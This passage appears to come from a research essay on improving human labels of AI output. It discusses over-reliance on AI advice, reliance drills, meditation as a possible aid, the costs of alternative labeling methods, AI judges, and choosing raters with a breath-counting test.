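*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes people as over-reliant if they trust an AI's advice when they would have decided better alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that people often follow AI recommendations even when this leads to worse results, so a person working with an AI frequently does worse than the AI alone.

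No trial appears to have tested whether mindfulness or metacognitive training reduces over-reliance on AI. The meditation trials described earlier didn't measure resistance to persuasion or flattery. Training could plausibly help, because someone who notices their relief at a confident answer may stop and check the answer. It could also backfire if it makes reviewers believe they are less biased than other people.

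Researchers have mostly tried other remedies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides them into methods that push people to consider the evidence themselves and methods that help them understand how reliable the system is. Explanations belong to the second group, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites evidence that they prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) recommends that organizations design interfaces that discourage hasty approvals, teach staff about the limits of AI and of people, and periodically reassess how much staff rely on AI.

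Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", which test whether people can recognize mistakes in AI-generated advice. An organization could run these drills early and late in a shift to measure fatigue, or surround some mistakes with praise for the reviewer to measure the effect of flattery. The drills would also have to include good advice, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. The drills are a proposal, so it isn't yet clear how well they predict performance in real work.

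Researchers could test meditation in a similar way. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), online workers labeled quotes on subjective questions, and some saw AI-written suggestions. A new trial could randomly assign raters to a meditation course or an active control, then include some clearly bad suggestions and count how often each group accepted them.

### What the alternatives cost

A short meditation course isn't especially expensive. The one in Baird's trial took each student about nine hours, so 25 raters would need about 225 paid hours, plus a teacher. Elicitation interviews cost more per label, because a half-hour interview takes an hour of paid time, half for the rater and half for the interviewer, to examine one choice. A rater spending two minutes on each pair could label 30 pairs in that hour.

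| Alternative | Extra cost | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized order | Almost none | Balances out position bias | Leaves the influence of length and tone |
| "No preference" option | Almost none | Avoids some arbitrary labels | Raters can use it to skip hard pairs |
| Confidence ratings | Seconds per label | Show which labels to recheck | The best evidence comes from factual tasks |
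| Repeated items | 10% more labels if a tenth repeat | Measure wavering | Miss consistent biases |
| Representative panel | Recruitment | Reflects the public's views | Doesn't stop individual wavering |
| Deliberation | Extra time per rater | Raises considerations that a rater missed | A persuasive person may sway the group |
| Subject experts | Higher pay | Catch errors that need special knowledge | Have no special authority over values |
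| AI judges | Little per label | Label in bulk | Can repeat one bias across all the labels |

A developer can combine most of these. With any panel, it can also shuffle responses, allow ties, or repeat some items. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) recommends similar checks for AI raters, including asking the same question in reversed form.

There is little evidence that deliberation improves labels. In Klingefjord's study, which borrowed from deliberative democracy but didn't bring participants together, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Learning this may help people respect a decision they dislike, but the finding doesn't show that they make better decisions.

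The case for experts is stronger, even on some questions without an answer key. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an AI judge trained on expert ratings of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Training on 262 rated critiques cut its error in ranking new ones by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. Most of the ratings came without written reasons, which take experts far more effort than ratings do. However, the error measures disagreement with the experts, so the judge would also have learned any mistakes they shared.

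In Lai's tests of AI judges, 1.6% to 62.4% of correct choices had unsound reasons, depending on the judge and the test. Stronger models generally did better, and the best models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, but it also wrote the reference reasons and checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. A developer would still need human labels to find out whether an AI judge's choices reflect human values.

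### Choosing raters by what they can do

If a developer does hire trained observers, years of practice are a poor way to choose them. Khalsa's meditators had practiced for at least 15 years and still detected their heartbeats no better than other people. A behavioral test is more useful because applicants have to demonstrate the skill.

Levinson, Stoll and colleagues (2014), in *A mind you can count on*, developed a breath-counting test. People repeatedly count their breaths from one to nine, pressing one button for each of the first eight and another for the ninth. If they lose count, they press a third button and start again. In the first study, 120 people made errors 22% of the time and caught only about 29% of those errors themselves. The test therefore measures how well people notice that their attention has slipped, a skill raters need.

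People who counted more accurately also reported being more aware of where their attention was ($r = 0.42$). Scores on two mindfulness questionnaires were only weakly related to accuracy ($r$ of about 0.2), so choosing people by questionnaire would produce quite a different panel from choosing them by counting accuracy. A group of 14 long-term meditators counted more accurately than 25 novices of similar age, but an average difference doesn't show that any particular meditator will do well. In a randomized trial, four weeks of practice improved counting more than memory training or no training did. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because people usually get better at a test they practice.

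One session isn't enough to rank applicants. When 54 people took the test again a week later, its reliability was 0.60. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would therefore be expected to score about 0.6 above it the second time. Averaging two sessions should raise the reliability to

$$\frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75$$

Breath counting also has nothing to do with values. A rater could count perfectly for half an hour and then choose a letter just because it was longer. Given how unrelated such skills were in Baird's trial, a good breath counter won't necessarily notice what influences their labels.

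Tests that resemble the job would be more informative. People applying to review an AI system's work could take a reliance drill, and those applying to flag arbitrary choices could label some pairs twice. Would-be interviewers could question a few raters while someone listens for leading questions. Giving the same tests to applicants who have never meditated would show whether the trained observers do the work any better.
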